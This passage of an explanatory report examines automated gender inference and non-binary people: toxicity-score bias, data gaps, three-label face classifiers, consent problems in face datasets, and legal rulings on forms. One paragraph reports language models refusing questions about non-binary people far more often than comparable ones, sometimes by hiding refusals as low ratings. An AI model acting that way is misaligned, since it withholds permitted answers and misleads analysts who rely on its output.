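The 2023 paper's figures show that profanity and toxicity scores are closely related, although the paper concludes that they are unrelated. Among she/they users, 14.9% of tweets contained profanity and 2.4% were both profane and highly toxic. So about 16% of their profane tweets got a high toxicity score, compared with under 2% of their other tweets. Profanity can't explain the gap in scores between groups, because the groups with higher scores swear less.

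The program may treat profanity differently depending on the surrounding text. It rated about 25% of profane tweets by he/they/xe users as highly toxic. For "she" users, the figure can't exceed 14%, even if all their highly toxic tweets contained profanity. The conference version omits the profanity analysis.

Dorn and colleagues suspect dialect bias, in which a program wrongly scores a community's way of speaking as offensive. Programs like Detoxify learn from comments that people have labelled, so a word that appears mostly in insults gets a high score. Queer people may use the same word affectionately among friends or to describe themselves, and the program would then score a friendly message as abuse. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research in which software too often classed drag queens' posts as hate speech.

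Some of the published examples are clearly errors. A non-binary user's post complaining about insects, with a swear word, scored 0.998, as did a post in which a user with binary pronouns quoted a death threat they had just received. The second case matters for the comparison because people who receive more abuse may also quote and discuss it more, which would raise their scores without any difference in dialect.

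It is also possible that some non-binary users really write more hostile tweets. The scores fit all three explanations. To tell them apart, people would have to read the tweets, and the 2023 paper proposes comparing the program's scores with labels from crowd workers and experts. Crowd workers who don't know the dialect could repeat the program's mistakes. Until someone makes that comparison for these tweets, the figures in the table show how Detoxify scores non-binary people's writing but aren't evidence of how polite it is.

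Dorn and colleagues collected 95,381 replies to tweets by 100 users from each group. The non-binary groups tended to receive more replies that the program scored as highly toxic, but if many of those replies came from queer friends, dialect bias would raise their scores too.

Choi et al. (2024) compared the offensive replies that users received before and after they added a social identity to their profile, and found no increase, even for sexual and gender minorities. This is compatible with the finding of Dorn and colleagues, who compared different groups of people, because those groups may also differ in what they post and who follows them. Non-binary people might therefore receive more hostility than men and women do for reasons other than the words in their bios. The result Choi et al. found for gender minorities as a whole might also not hold for non-binary people.

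### Who is missing from the data

All these profile studies describe people who chose to declare something. The Pew Research Center checked the profiles of 1,021 American adults on Twitter in 2022 and found that 27% had written nothing beyond the required names. Tucker and Jones found a pronoun list in only 4.61% of active accounts, and their sample excluded people who never tweet. Dorn and colleagues could include only accounts that were still public in September 2022, so they missed anyone who had made an account private, perhaps to escape harassment.

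Tucker and Jones found that the bios of people who list pronouns contained more left-wing political terms, more words for gender and sexuality and more references to gaming than the bios of people who don't, and fewer references to religion, sport, finance and right-wing politics. People who list pronouns also tended to follow one another. This research would miss a non-binary churchgoer in a conservative town who lists no pronouns, so the non-binary people it covers are probably younger, more political and more connected to other queer users than non-binary people as a whole.

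Jiang and colleagues found that users who later added non-binary pronouns to their bios had retweeted people with such pronouns more than three times as often as an average user without pronouns. Seeing others list pronouns may encourage people to do the same, or similar people may find each other first, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. They stress that the finding concerns willingness to disclose pronouns and does not mean that gender identity is infectious.

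Nearly all of this evidence is in English, and searching for pronouns doesn't transfer easily to other languages. Tucker and Jones found the Portuguese list ela/dela ("she/her") in about two of every 10,000 American bios. In Japanese, speakers can signal gender through their word for "I" and through particles at the end of a sentence. *Is Japanese gendered language used on Twitter?* (2020) tracked such words in 26.7 million tweets, where a list of third-person pronouns would be little help. Italian marks gender on many words besides pronouns. *The role of language in nonbinary identity construction* used interviews with 40 non-binary Italian speakers to explore how they deal with this, since a search for pronouns would have shown little of it.

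Even in English, researchers can't use neutral language in place of a declaration of gender. *Using Sociolinguistic Variables to Reveal Changing Attitudes Towards Sexuality and Gender* (2021) measured how often people on Reddit and Twitter choose gendered words for a person over neutral ones. Neutral words became more common on both sites, but communities devoted to gender and sexuality, except asexual ones, used gendered words more than other communities did. People who talk about gender need words for it, so a researcher who looked for non-binary people by their avoidance of gendered words would search the wrong communities.

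Most of this research uses Twitter because its data used to be easy to get. The 2019 audit used Instagram photos and the count of non-binary programmers used GitHub, but both also depend on people declaring their gender. *Building and Restructuring Social Media Platforms for Non-Binary Users* (2023) asked non-binary people about their experiences on several platforms, but it was a pilot for a larger survey. A search of Twitter profiles can't show how non-binary people present themselves on video sites such as TikTok, where a face and voice may matter more than a bio.

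Access to X's data has since narrowed. Dorn and colleagues blame their small sample of replies on trouble getting data after the company changed hands in October 2022. Tucker and Jones stopped their analysis in mid-2022, partly because Twitter's data feed became unreliable that August. Followerwonk's search tool for X no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the study of 1,980 bios in the same way. The site's users may also have changed, and one of the study's two authors told PsyPost that the findings do not necessarily describe its current users (*Scientific analysis of massive Twitter datasets links preferred pronoun lists to left-wing*, 2023).

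### From a group to one person

A word can be much more common among non-binary people than among others and still be nearly useless for identifying them. Suppose 5% of non-binary users and 0.5% of everyone else call themselves a witch in their bio. If 3,000 of a million users are non-binary, 150 non-binary users and 4,985 others would use the word. A program that labelled every self-described witch non-binary would be wrong 97% of the time.

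Combining many clues works better than using one, but by less than the group differences might suggest. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to sort users into three categories, "he", "she" and non-binary, using their tweets, account statistics and the users they mentioned, with the bios removed. They measured success with the macro-F1 score, which reflects both how many of a group's members the program finds and how often it is right when it assigns a user to that group. With 10,000 users in each category, the program scored 47%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

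The program was far better at predicting from tweets whether users listed any pronouns than at predicting which pronouns they listed. It scored 85% on whether they listed any, where chance would give 50%.

The test with three categories was also easier than classifying people in real life. It had as many non-binary users as men or women, so their rarity could not distort the results as it does in the witch example. Everyone in it had published their pronouns, so the researchers could check the classifications against them. This check is impossible for people who have declared nothing. They may be men or women who see no need to mention their gender, or non-binary people who have told nobody and who may write quite differently from those who are open about it.

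Jiang and colleagues worried that others could use their technique to find and target gender-nonconforming people, so they did not release their data or labels. The technique's low accuracy is only partial protection, because someone who wanted to harass non-binary people might not care how many of the accounts it flagged belonged to anyone else.

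## Adding a third category or a scale

A two-label classifier misidentifies every non-binary person because it has no label for them. The obvious fix is to add a third label. Developers would collect photographs of people who say they are non-binary, train a classifier on them, and have it return "non-binary" for similar faces.

Adding a non-binary label helps only if the program assigns it to the right people. To learn to do this, the program needs suitable photographs containing visual cues that it can use to recognise non-binary people it has never seen.

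### An attempt with 67 public figures

Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) tried adding a third category in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*. They built two collections of face images from the web. One has 12,000 images of 168 white, Asian and African men and women, including 21 LGBTQ people. The other has 2,000 images of 67 non-binary people.

Wu and colleagues took the non-binary labels from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities, which they chose because the people on it are public figures with known identities. They recorded 24 of the 67 people as non-binary, 16 as genderfluid, 11 as genderqueer and the rest under terms such as "agender", then merged them all into one class.

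A public statement of identity is better ground truth than a stranger's guess, provided Wikipedia's editors reported it accurately. But the label applies to the person rather than to each photo, so a picture taken years before someone came out would still be labelled non-binary, and a genderfluid person would have the same label in every picture. Quaresmini and Zanotti mention a proposal to attach a time to each gender label, which would solve part of this problem.

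Wu and colleagues began with an ordinary two-label network, trained on the Adience database. It was right about 94.4% of Adience's test photos but only 51.7% of the new ones, two-fifths of which showed non-binary people. They then used transfer learning, which means keeping most of a trained network and retraining the rest for a new task. They did this in three ways:

- They kept the layers that extract features from a face and replaced the final part with one that chooses between three labels.
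- They kept most of those layers and added four new ones.
- They replaced the final part of VGG16, a widely used image recognition network.

Each of the three programs gave a probability for each label, and another program used all nine probabilities to choose the final label. The training photos included 1,019 of non-binary people and 1,500 of men and women, and the researchers repeated some of the men's photos to even out the classes.

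| Recall | Men | Women | Non-binary people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-label network | 87.9% | 85.8% | 0% | 51.7% |
| New final part | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| Four new layers | 84.1% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 88.2% |
| VGG16 | 85.7% | 83.4% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| All three combined | 90.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 90.4% |

The repair appeared to work. Recall for non-binary people rose from 0% to 92%, and the combined program also did slightly better than the original on men and women.

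### Gender, styling or fame

The 92% is a share of photos, and there were about 30 photos for each non-binary person. Half of the photos went into training and a quarter into the final test. If the researchers shuffled the photos without regard to who was in them, nearly everyone in the test would also have been in the training data. The program could then have scored well by recognising individuals, without learning anything about non-binary people in general.

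The paper does not report that the researchers kept each person's photos in a single part of the data, which would have ruled this out. Wu and colleagues also found that their retrained networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on training photos than on others, which they took as a sign of overfitting, where a program partly memorises its examples. Even with a strict separation, a quarter of the 67 people would be only about 17, too few to support a claim about non-binary people in general.

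Styling may have helped too. The paper illustrates its non-binary collection with Adore Delano, Aja and Courtney Act, all drag performers from the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*. A program trained on many such pictures might learn to detect wigs, stage make-up or professional lighting. It would then label a cisgender man in drag "non-binary" and miss Robin in an ordinary selfie. But make-up can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues noticed that the program was more likely to misclassify people in heavy make-up.

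The non-binary photos came from one collection and most of the others from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as more stage photography in one, would help a program tell the groups apart. A better test would use photos of non-binary people who are not famous, alongside men and women of similar age and style, none of whom appear in the training data.

### Whether identity is visible

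Some critics think no improvement to the classifier could make automated gender classification work. Hamidi and colleagues interviewed a non-binary technologist who had worked on face recognition research and who said it was "not even a matter of adding more categories". The technologist thought nobody could map appearance onto gender with anything close to accuracy. Non-binary people have no appearance in common, so a program has no shared features to learn.

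A developer could reply that the members of a class don't need to share a feature. Software recognises chairs, though they don't all have the same shape. If non-binary people choose certain haircuts or clothes more often than others do, a program could use that to do better than chance. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that appearance contains no information about gender, since the labels in the 2019 audit of commercial services matched the identity of most trans men and women.

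The reply is much weaker for two people who look alike. Suppose a woman called Dana has the same features, hair and taste in clothes as Robin. A face classifier uses only the image, so it will give both the same label and be wrong about at least one. More training photos won't help, because photos don't show the difference between them.

The same problem arises with larger numbers. Suppose 100 people look like Robin, of whom 98 are women and two are non-binary. The most accurate program would label all 100 "woman", which gives 98% accuracy and a recall of zero for non-binary people. To be sure of labeling those two correctly, it would have to label everyone "non-binary" and misgender the 98 women.

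How much this matters depends on how many non-binary people look like the men and women around them, which the example can't show. A third label could be right about most non-binary people if most of them had a look that was rare among everyone else. The Canadian survey of misgendering suggests otherwise, since nearly half of its non-binary respondents said that cisgender people never realised they were non-binary without being told.

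Using "non-binary" for people whom observers perceive as non-binary, regardless of how they identify, is difficult because observers have no clear idea of what a non-binary person looks like. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, collected 316 descriptions of people's bodies and appearance, such as "a chiseled jawline". They asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, on a scale from 1 to 7.

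Participants agreed most about women and least about non-binary people. Fewer features scored highest for non-binary people than for women or for men, and those that did seldom led by a statistically significant margin. Ratings for non-binary people also tended to rise with those for women and those for men, so features that seemed typical of non-binary people often seemed typical of women or men too.

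The study measured what Americans expect people to say, so it can't show how non-binary people look. But it suggests that annotators who had to sort photos into "man", "woman" and "non-binary" would disagree most about the third label, and that a program trained on their answers would learn from inconsistent labels.

### Whose photographs

People who are open about their gender have not necessarily agreed to help software recognise it. The HRT Transgender Dataset, named after hormone replacement therapy, is a well-documented example of this problem. It covers trans people on hormones rather than non-binary people specifically, but a dataset of non-binary faces could have the same problems.

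Karl Ricanek's team at the University of North Carolina Wilmington took the pictures from YouTube videos in which 38 trans people recorded how they changed over a year or more on hormones. Trans people often make such videos to inform each other. Ricanek wanted face recognition software to keep matching people after hormones had changed their faces, and suggested that terrorists might take hormones to cross a border undetected. *Feeling fixes* (Keyes and Austin, 2022) puts the number of images at over a million, while *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* (Kayser-Bril) gives about 10,000. The larger figure may count every frame of video.

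After critical press coverage in 2017, Ricanek said he had tried to get the video makers' consent, had shared only links to the videos, and had stopped sharing them in 2014. He also said he had not intended the data to harm anyone. Keyes and Austin obtained about 90 of the team's emails under a public records law, which contradict much of his account. In 2015 one of his colleagues wrote that the team had compiled the videos without the subjects' "written concern", apparently meaning consent. The university had not considered the project subject to ethics review.

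The dataset remained accessible after it was taken down. The team had approved all 16 requests for it, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and Keyes and Austin found signs that several recipients had passed it on. The recipients who answered their questions said that Ricanek had never asked them to delete their copies. In April 2021 the complete video files were still online without a password. Keyes and Austin reconstructed 29 of the videos, and for 17 of them found the maker's name, email address or other social media accounts. They wrote to seven of the people in the dataset, none of whom replied.

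Developers can collect faces with consent, as Sony AI did for FHIBE. This is expensive, but it meets the ethical objection. A statistical objection remains, because non-binary people who volunteer for a public dataset may not look like those who have told nobody they are non-binary.

### What image generators draw

Image generators are another way to see what software learns about non-binary people from pictures on the web. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) gave DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion the same requests with different gender terms. The requests included a person at a corporate event and a smiling person stroking a dog. Six annotators recorded what was in 984 of the resulting pictures.

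Text or symbols appeared in 28% of the pictures for non-binary terms, significantly more than in those for plain words such as "woman". This is probably because web images with "non-binary" in their captions are often posters, badges or diagrams. Implied nudity appeared in 12% of the pictures for trans terms, also significantly more than for the plain words. Safeguards also led DALL·E 2 to refuse some requests for a trans person stroking a dog, although it accepted the same request for a man or a woman.

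Later generators had related problems. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) cites an April 2024 *Wired* investigation, which found that DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Sora drew queer people as stereotypes, for example with purple hair. For *Erasing ‘Ugly’ from the Internet* (2025), researchers generated 5,984 images and had women and non-binary people rate 1,200 of them. When the prompts described traits that people often consider unattractive, the raters judged the non-binary people in the images to be younger than the women. This concerned the researchers because 22% of all the generated images had explicit content.

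Image generators seem to produce almost no pictures of non-binary people when a prompt mentions only "a person", judging by the pictures that Girrbach and colleagues had a model label. When a prompt asks for non-binary people, the generators may show them with purple hair.

This matters for a third label because developers increasingly train models on generated images when real ones are scarce. A classifier that learned "non-binary" from these images would learn the stereotype, and its developers might not notice if they also tested it on generated faces.

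Image generators sometimes produce people with a mixture of masculine and feminine features, but observers interpret them differently. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers sorted pictures of people at work into "male", "female" and "unknown". They attributed the mixed features to faults in the generators, not to an attempt at diversity. They may have been right about those pictures, but another team could use the same faces as examples of non-binary people. A developer would therefore first have to decide which interpretation to train the program on.

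Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 35 people who were not cisgender, 71% of them non-binary and all with some knowledge of AI. Of seven possible remedies for bad images, respondents were by far the most satisfied with training the generators on more pictures of people like themselves. They disliked the idea of generators ignoring words such as "non-binary". Respondents therefore supported better data, at least for drawing non-binary people on request. Classifiers could use the same data for a different purpose, deciding which strangers are non-binary, and some respondents feared what others might do with a labelled collection.

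### Who would use a working detector

Ungless and colleagues share that fear and release their images only on request, because someone could use them to train a program that identifies people who are not cisgender. A trans technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed described the worst use of gender classifiers as "being able to out any trans person".

A detector could be dangerous in this way even if most of the people it labeled non-binary were not. Suppose that the combined program from 2020 worked as well on strangers as it did in its test, and that someone ran it on staff photos from a company with 2,000 employees, six of them non-binary. It would probably identify five or six of them. In the test, it also mislabeled about 80 of the 750 photos of men and women. The published results don't show how many of those 80 it labeled non-binary, but if it was half, the program would also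 give that label to about 106 men and women at the company.

About 95% of the people the classifier labelled "non-binary" would be men or women. That would make it too inaccurate for an employer to use in deciding how to address people, but someone who wanted to harass non-binary colleagues could use it to narrow their search from 2,000 people to about 112.

A more accurate program would misgender fewer people but produce a shorter, more dangerous list. The benefit and the risk would fall on different people. A correct label might spare Robin, who is open about their gender, an irritating greeting, while a colleague who has told nobody could lose control over who knows.

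### Scales, descriptions and silence

Other proposals avoid claiming that anyone is non-binary. They change what the output measures, so that it describes appearance or admits doubt.

| Output | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One scale from feminine to masculine | The balance of feminine and masculine signs, as observers see them | Identity, and how strong the signs of each kind are |
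| Separate scores for femininity and masculinity | The strength of each kind of sign, as observers see it | Identity, and any agreement on what the two words mean |
| Clarifai's "gender appearance" | Which of "masculine" and "feminine" fits better | Identity, and anyone in between |
| Descriptions such as "long hair" | Visible features | Gender, though readers may guess it |
| No answer at low confidence | The program's doubt between its labels | Identity, and the reason for the doubt |

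Wu and colleagues planned a single scale from femininity to masculinity as their next step. Unlike two labels, a scale can record that one face looks slightly feminine and another strongly feminine. But they hoped to represent gender identity by measuring expression, and no scale of appearance can distinguish Robin from Dana. The measurements they proposed include the roll, pitch and yaw of the head, which describe only which way a person is facing.

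A single scale can also give the same score to people who look very different. Suppose observers score faces from 0 to 6 for femininity (F) and for masculinity (M), and the scale records F − M. Someone with a full beard and bright lipstick might get F = 5 and M = 5, while someone with few signs of either might get F = 1 and M = 1. Both would get 0 on the scale, but recording F and M separately would distinguish them.

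Researchers already use separate scores when people describe themselves. In *Investigating students' gender expression and its relation to sense of belonging* (2026), physics students rated their own masculinity, femininity and androgyny, and how they thought others saw them. All 26 students interviewed used stereotypes to explain their ratings, and 17 also had more complicated ideas that they often found hard to put into words. One described masculinity and femininity as "vibes I get on an individual person". A classifier working from images could at best estimate how others see someone. The average of many observers' impressions may be stable enough to estimate, though it would change with the observers and their culture.

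Scales suit generated pictures better than pictures of real people, because generated people have no gender identity to mislabel. *NonbAInary* (2026), an interactive installation about how Midjourney depicts gender, arranges its data along a spectrum called the Gender Diamond.

Clarifai's field still had only two labels, masculine and feminine, even for an androgynous face. Its more accurate name also does little to protect people once a customer copies the label into a database column headed "gender".

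Descriptive labels go further and drop gendered words. "Long hair" is true of both Robin and Dana, whatever either of them says about their gender. Researchers in accessibility and AI ethics have recommended such descriptions for pictures of people whose identity nobody can confirm.

Wan and colleagues tested whether these descriptions are neutral. Participants associated 53% of the 316 features significantly more with one gender than with the others, so a caption that mentions "a defined waist" may still make readers think of a woman. The team also trained a model to predict the participants' ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with ratings that were not used in training, where 1 would be perfect. A company could use a similar model to guess gender from neutral descriptions, which Wan and colleagues warn against.

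A developer could favour features from the other 47%, but the study had only about 17 ratings per feature for each gender, so some of these features may have associations it was too small to detect. Even a suggestive description has an advantage over a label, because the stored record is still true if a reader wrongly concludes that Robin is a woman.

When a program assigns no gender label, one can infer little about the person from that. Girrbach and colleagues inspected a sample of the generated people their model had marked "unclear" to see whether they might look non-binary. They found people in shadow, people too small or blurred to make out, infants, isolated body parts and non-human creatures, but saw no evidence of non-binary people.

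Language models can also abstain selectively. Wan and colleagues put their question about physical features to 16 models, and several declined to answer far more often when the question was about a non-binary person. The reason given in one reply was that non-binary people can have any eye shape, just like anyone else. This is equally true of women and men, about whom the models usually answered. Models sometimes refused by choosing the lowest rating, "not likely at all". An analyst who averaged the ratings without reading the replies would mistake these refusals for confident claims that non-binary people lack the feature.

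## Asking people, letting them correct the system, or not inferring gender

Even with a third label, a classifier is still guessing a person's gender. An organisation can instead ask people their gender, let them correct the classifier's guess, or do without the information. Courts and lawmakers have begun to set rules for all three approaches, though mostly in disputes about forms and records rather than classifiers.

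### What to ask

Self-description means that people state their own gender, either in their own words or by choosing from a list that leaves room for other answers. Keyes recommends that researchers use it instead of classifiers, but suggests that designers first consider whether the product has to treat people differently by gender at all, and whether gender is the information they need. Advertisers, for example, use gender to predict what people will buy, but can often predict this more directly from people's behaviour or interests.

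If a question is still necessary, its wording depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | What to ask | Can people skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing a customer | The name, title or pronouns they want, with "no title" as an option | Yes, because a name is enough |
| Measuring pay gaps or describing a survey sample | Gender: woman, man, non-binary, a space for other words, or "prefer not to say" | Yes, if analysts report how many people did |
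| Interpreting a medical test | The fact that affects the result, such as hormone treatment or sex recorded at birth | Only if the result doesn't depend on it |
| Recommending clothes | Size and style | No gender question needed |

Fasken's *A Verdict Making Waves in a Hair Salon* (2026), a law firm's bulletin for Canadian employers, advises deleting questions about sex or gender that serve no purpose. Where a question is justified, it recommends adding either "I prefer not to say" or a more inclusive option such as "X". These additions have different effects. If a form offers only "man", "woman" and "I prefer not to say", Robin, the non-binary person with the they/she profile, can complete it without giving a false answer, but the data will lack Robin's gender, as well as that of men and women who choose the same option for privacy.

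Some organisations need to know both sex and gender. POLQM (2019), a laboratory quality office at the University of British Columbia, presented a two-step question from the Fenway Institute that asks first for the sex a person was assigned at birth and then for their gender. A laboratory may have a use for both answers, but on a shop's website they would reveal which customers are trans without helping the shop sell anything.

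### What asking costs

Many people don't answer when asked their gender. Only 14% of the authors whom Lockhart and colleagues emailed took part in their survey, and by one count 0.7% of respondents were non-binary. If none of the people who didn't respond were non-binary, the share among everyone emailed would be 0.1%. That is unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule it out. The share could also be higher than 0.7% if non-binary authors were less willing to reply.

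Some people also answer wrongly, by accident or as a joke, which can greatly distort the count of a small group. Suppose a population of one million includes 3,000 non-binary people, and 0.3% of everyone else wrongly ticks "non-binary". That adds 2,991 people, so about half of those recorded as non-binary would be men or women. The same errors would hardly change the figures for men and women. An evaluator who treats self-description as ground truth should therefore check surprising results, for example by asking people to confirm their answer.

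Storing people's answers about their gender creates the kind of list that worries those who defend binary labels as a way to protect non-binary people. But someone who fears exposure can skip an optional question, which they can't do when a camera classifies them without their knowledge.

Asking is also impossible in some cases. Authors who have died can't fill in a survey, and a shop can't question everyone who walks past its window. The shop could ask a random sample of 400 visitors, which would estimate the share of women to within about five percentage points. But at American rates, the sample would probably include only one or two non-binary people, so the shop would learn almost nothing about them.

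For old social media posts, Keyes suggests looking at how users describe themselves, such as by their pronouns, the word "enby", or trans-specific hashtags like #GirlsLikeUs. This at least starts from people's own words. The later studies of Twitter bios used much the same method, which gave no information about the many users who had not stated their gender.

### Forms with no true answer

Asking people their gender doesn't help non-binary people if none of the available answers is true for them. A hair salon's online booking form made customers choose between a "service for men" and a "service for women". According to Fasken, Quebec's human rights tribunal ordered the salon in 2026 to pay $500 to a non-binary customer who had refused to complete the form.

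The salon had told the customer to pick either option because the stylist would adjust the service on the day. The salon later offered three free haircuts to settle the dispute. The tribunal held that people would still have had to give false information about themselves to book online, and it did not matter that the salon had meant no harm. Customers without a booking paid more and had to hope that a stylist was free. The tribunal said that the salon could have taken the customer's booking by phone or in person, or charged them the online price without an appointment.

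Alexis Labrecque, a co-owner of the salon, told Global News that the website was simply built that way in 2023 and that the salon added another option a few months later. Labrecque warned that any business with a similar form could now be sued. The customer, Migneault, saw the ruling as an important precedent because non-binary people hardly appear in case law. The owners have said they will ask a court to review the ruling.

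The salon presumably wanted to know how long an appointment would take, which depends more on the haircut than on the customer's gender. A choice between short and long hair would have worked for everyone, including women with short hair.

Medical laboratories have a better reason to ask about sex, but they can still ask badly. Three patients complained about their treatment in 2019 in *Moses and others v. Lifelabs LP*, which the BC Human Rights Tribunal's *Recently released decisions* (2026) dates to 29 October 2026. CityNews' *B.C. lab ordered to pay $32K for misgendering transgender, non-binary patients* (2026) reports that LifeLabs and a subsidiary must pay $32,000 in damages. Staff had told Noa Moses, a non-binary patient, to choose male or female. The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026) adds that staff questioned Moses close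 to a waiting area and tried to phone Moses' doctor to ask which marker to use. When they couldn't reach the doctor, they refused to take blood until Moses chose.

Another patient could not update the gender marker in their medical records. The third skipped a necessary cancer screening to avoid being misgendered on lab reports again. Tribunal member Theressa Etmanski accepted that a patient's sex may be medically relevant, but found no evidence that the company's standard was medically necessary or justified.

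The reported findings concern what staff demanded, who overheard it and what the company's records contained, not a gender classifier. CityNews reports that LifeLabs must update its policies and staff training and provide private spaces for such conversations, but mentions no order to change software. But record-keeping software can contribute to problems like these. POLQM noted in 2019 that most institutions had no technical means to collect, store or display a patient's gender identity.

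Asking non-binary people about their gender can expose them, just as a classifier can. In the LifeLabs case, Moses had to discuss their gender where strangers could hear, and an extra box on the form would not necessarily have prevented this.

In *Mousse*, decided in January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied data protection law, rather than discrimination law, to a form that asked for customers' titles. An association had challenged the French railway company SNCF Connect for requiring customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket. European law allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The court held that a railway does not need a passenger's title to carry out a transport contract, because it can write to customers with a neutral greeting.

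Under that reasoning, the solution for Robin is a form that doesn't ask for a title, rather than one that offers a third title. The court did not consider software that guesses gender. But if a railway doesn't need a customer's title to sell a ticket, it probably doesn't need to infer their gender from their face either.

American federal policy has moved away from asking people their gender. The executive order of January 2025 states that there are two sexes, male and female, and that a person's sex cannot change. It requires federal agencies to offer only those two answers on forms that ask about sex, and forbids them to ask about gender identity. The State Department also stopped issuing passports marked "X". The order reflects the view that sex is the category that matters, but unlike Sullivan's British review, it doesn't allow a separate question about gender. It doesn't regulate what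 private companies' classifiers return. Non-binary Americans can still describe their gender in a private survey, but not on most federal forms.

### Guessing first and correcting afterwards

Face classifiers rarely let people correct the gender they assign. In *Fairness Through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a compromise in which software guesses a person's gender and the person can overrule the guess. They model this on conversation, where a friend can correct someone who uses the wrong pronoun for them, and a decent speaker apologises and remembers.

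If Robin used an app with this feature, it would work as follows:

1. Robin submits a photo, and a neural network returns "woman". The developers have trained it on photos labelled "male" and "female", which they treat as "man" and "woman".
2. The app displays the guess and asks Robin to type the correct label if it is wrong, or leave the box blank if it is right.
3. Robin has five seconds to reply. If Robin types nothing, the app counts this as agreement and keeps "woman".
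4. If Robin types "man", "woman" or "non-binary", the app replaces its guess with that answer.
5. If Robin types anything else, the app keeps "woman".

At the last step, someone who typed "agender" would get the original guess back. If a programmer followed the published instructions literally, the same would happen to someone who typed "nonbinary" without a hyphen, which is how the Gender Census spells it. Quaresmini and Zanotti say that developers can easily extend the list of labels. A menu would avoid the spelling problem. Their system is only a preliminary prototype, so these details may change.

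Treating silence as agreement is a more serious weakness. Let *a* be the share of men and women whom the program guesses correctly, and *c* the share of wrongly labelled users who correct it in time. The final labels are then right for this share of each group:

men and women: a + (1 − a) × c

non-binary people: c

The second formula is simple because the network can't initially label anyone "non-binary", so every non-binary user has to correct it. The table shows the results for a program that classifies 98% of men and women correctly.

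| Wrongly labelled users who reply in time | Men and women with the right final label | Non-binary people with the right final label |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 98.3% | 13% |
| 60% | 99.2% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 90% |

The 13% is the share of non-binary respondents in the Canadian survey of misgendering who said they corrected people most or all of the time. Correcting an app may be much easier than correcting a colleague, so the share who would correct an app could be far higher. But five seconds is short for anyone who is distracted, uses a screen reader or types slowly. Someone on a crowded bus may also not want to type "non-binary" where others can see it.

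The app could instead record "no answer" for people who don't reply. It would keep no wrong labels for them, but it would also lose many correct labels for men and women. Quaresmini and Zanotti recognise that putting the burden of correction on marginalised people may itself be unjust, and plan to study this.

#### Would the program learn?

Users could also opt in to letting the developers add their photo and corrected label to the training data. The developers would check the program at fixed intervals, such as once a year, and update it once it had become accurate enough for non-binary people. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect this accuracy to rise as more non-binary people take part.

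More photos might raise a face classifier's accuracy a little, but they can't help it distinguish a non-binary person from a woman who looks the same. Errors could also enter the data if a non-binary user agreed to share a photo but missed the five-second deadline for correcting the label, because the program would then learn from the label "woman".

Quaresmini and Zanotti summarise the long-term prospects in a formula, where U is the usefulness of a gender classifier at time t, A its accuracy, and L the incompleteness of its label set:

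U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

They expect both accuracy and incompleteness to increase, accuracy because the program learns, and incompleteness because the words people use for their gender change and old labels go out of date. Usefulness, the ratio of accuracy to incompleteness, grows only if accuracy grows proportionally faster. Suppose accuracy rises 10%, from 0.80 to 0.88, while incompleteness rises 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12. The ratio falls from 8.0 to about 7.3, so the classifier is less useful even though it is more accurate.

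Nobody has tested this relation, and Quaresmini and Zanotti call for studies that follow real systems over time. It would be hard to test because they do not define a unit for incompleteness. If L is the share of people whom no label fits, the formula partly counts them twice, since they already lower the accuracy. The formula is also undefined if the labels fit everyone, because L would be zero. L could also fall if developers kept adding labels, contrary to the assumption that it rises. The formula is best read as a reminder that accuracy on a fixed list of labels is not enough.

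#### Why not simply ask?

Quaresmini and Zanotti raise the obvious objection to their own system. If users have to check the result anyway, the app could ask for their gender instead of guessing it. They largely accept this criticism. Their system is slower and less automatic than an ordinary classifier, but they think letting people affirm their gender justifies this. They also make a practical argument that the corrections could, with consent, help build more inclusive datasets.

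Letting users correct the system's guess answers people who would prefer a fully automatic classifier, but not people who would prefer to ask users their gender. Guessing first takes at least as long as the program's run time plus the user's reply, while asking takes about as long as the reply alone. Asking also doesn't begin by telling Robin that they are a woman. The guess saves most men and women a tap or two at most. If the purpose is to collect photos for a dataset, developers can ask for those directly too.

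Letting people correct the system makes more sense when it already guesses their gender. Twitter would have done better to show users the gender it inferred and let them change it to "non-binary", even if never inferring it would have been better still. Quaresmini and Zanotti take this practical view. They start from the fact that companies widely use gender classifiers, but don't defend the practice.

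#### No access decisions

People might also lie. If a car park reserved its best spaces for women and assigned them using a classifier that people could correct, a man could change his label to "female" and take one. Quaresmini and Zanotti respond that a classifier's output should never decide who may use a service or receive a benefit, so people would have nothing to gain by lying.

This condition would exclude Giggle, the Australian women-only app that screened users' selfies. Quaresmini and Zanotti object to using a classifier to decide who can join a women-only platform, not to the platform being women-only. Roxanne Tickle won her case against the app under an Australian law that defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance and mannerisms. That definition could help a non-binary person whom a business turns away because of how they look. But the ruling did not decide whether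 a women's app must admit someone who says they are not a woman.

The condition is sensible, but it leaves the feedback system with few uses. The system can't control access or work on a billboard, where passers-by can't reply. Quaresmini and Zanotti think it is realistic only on devices such as smartphones, in social media and shopping apps. Those apps are also where a company can most easily ask people their gender.

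#### A legal right to correction

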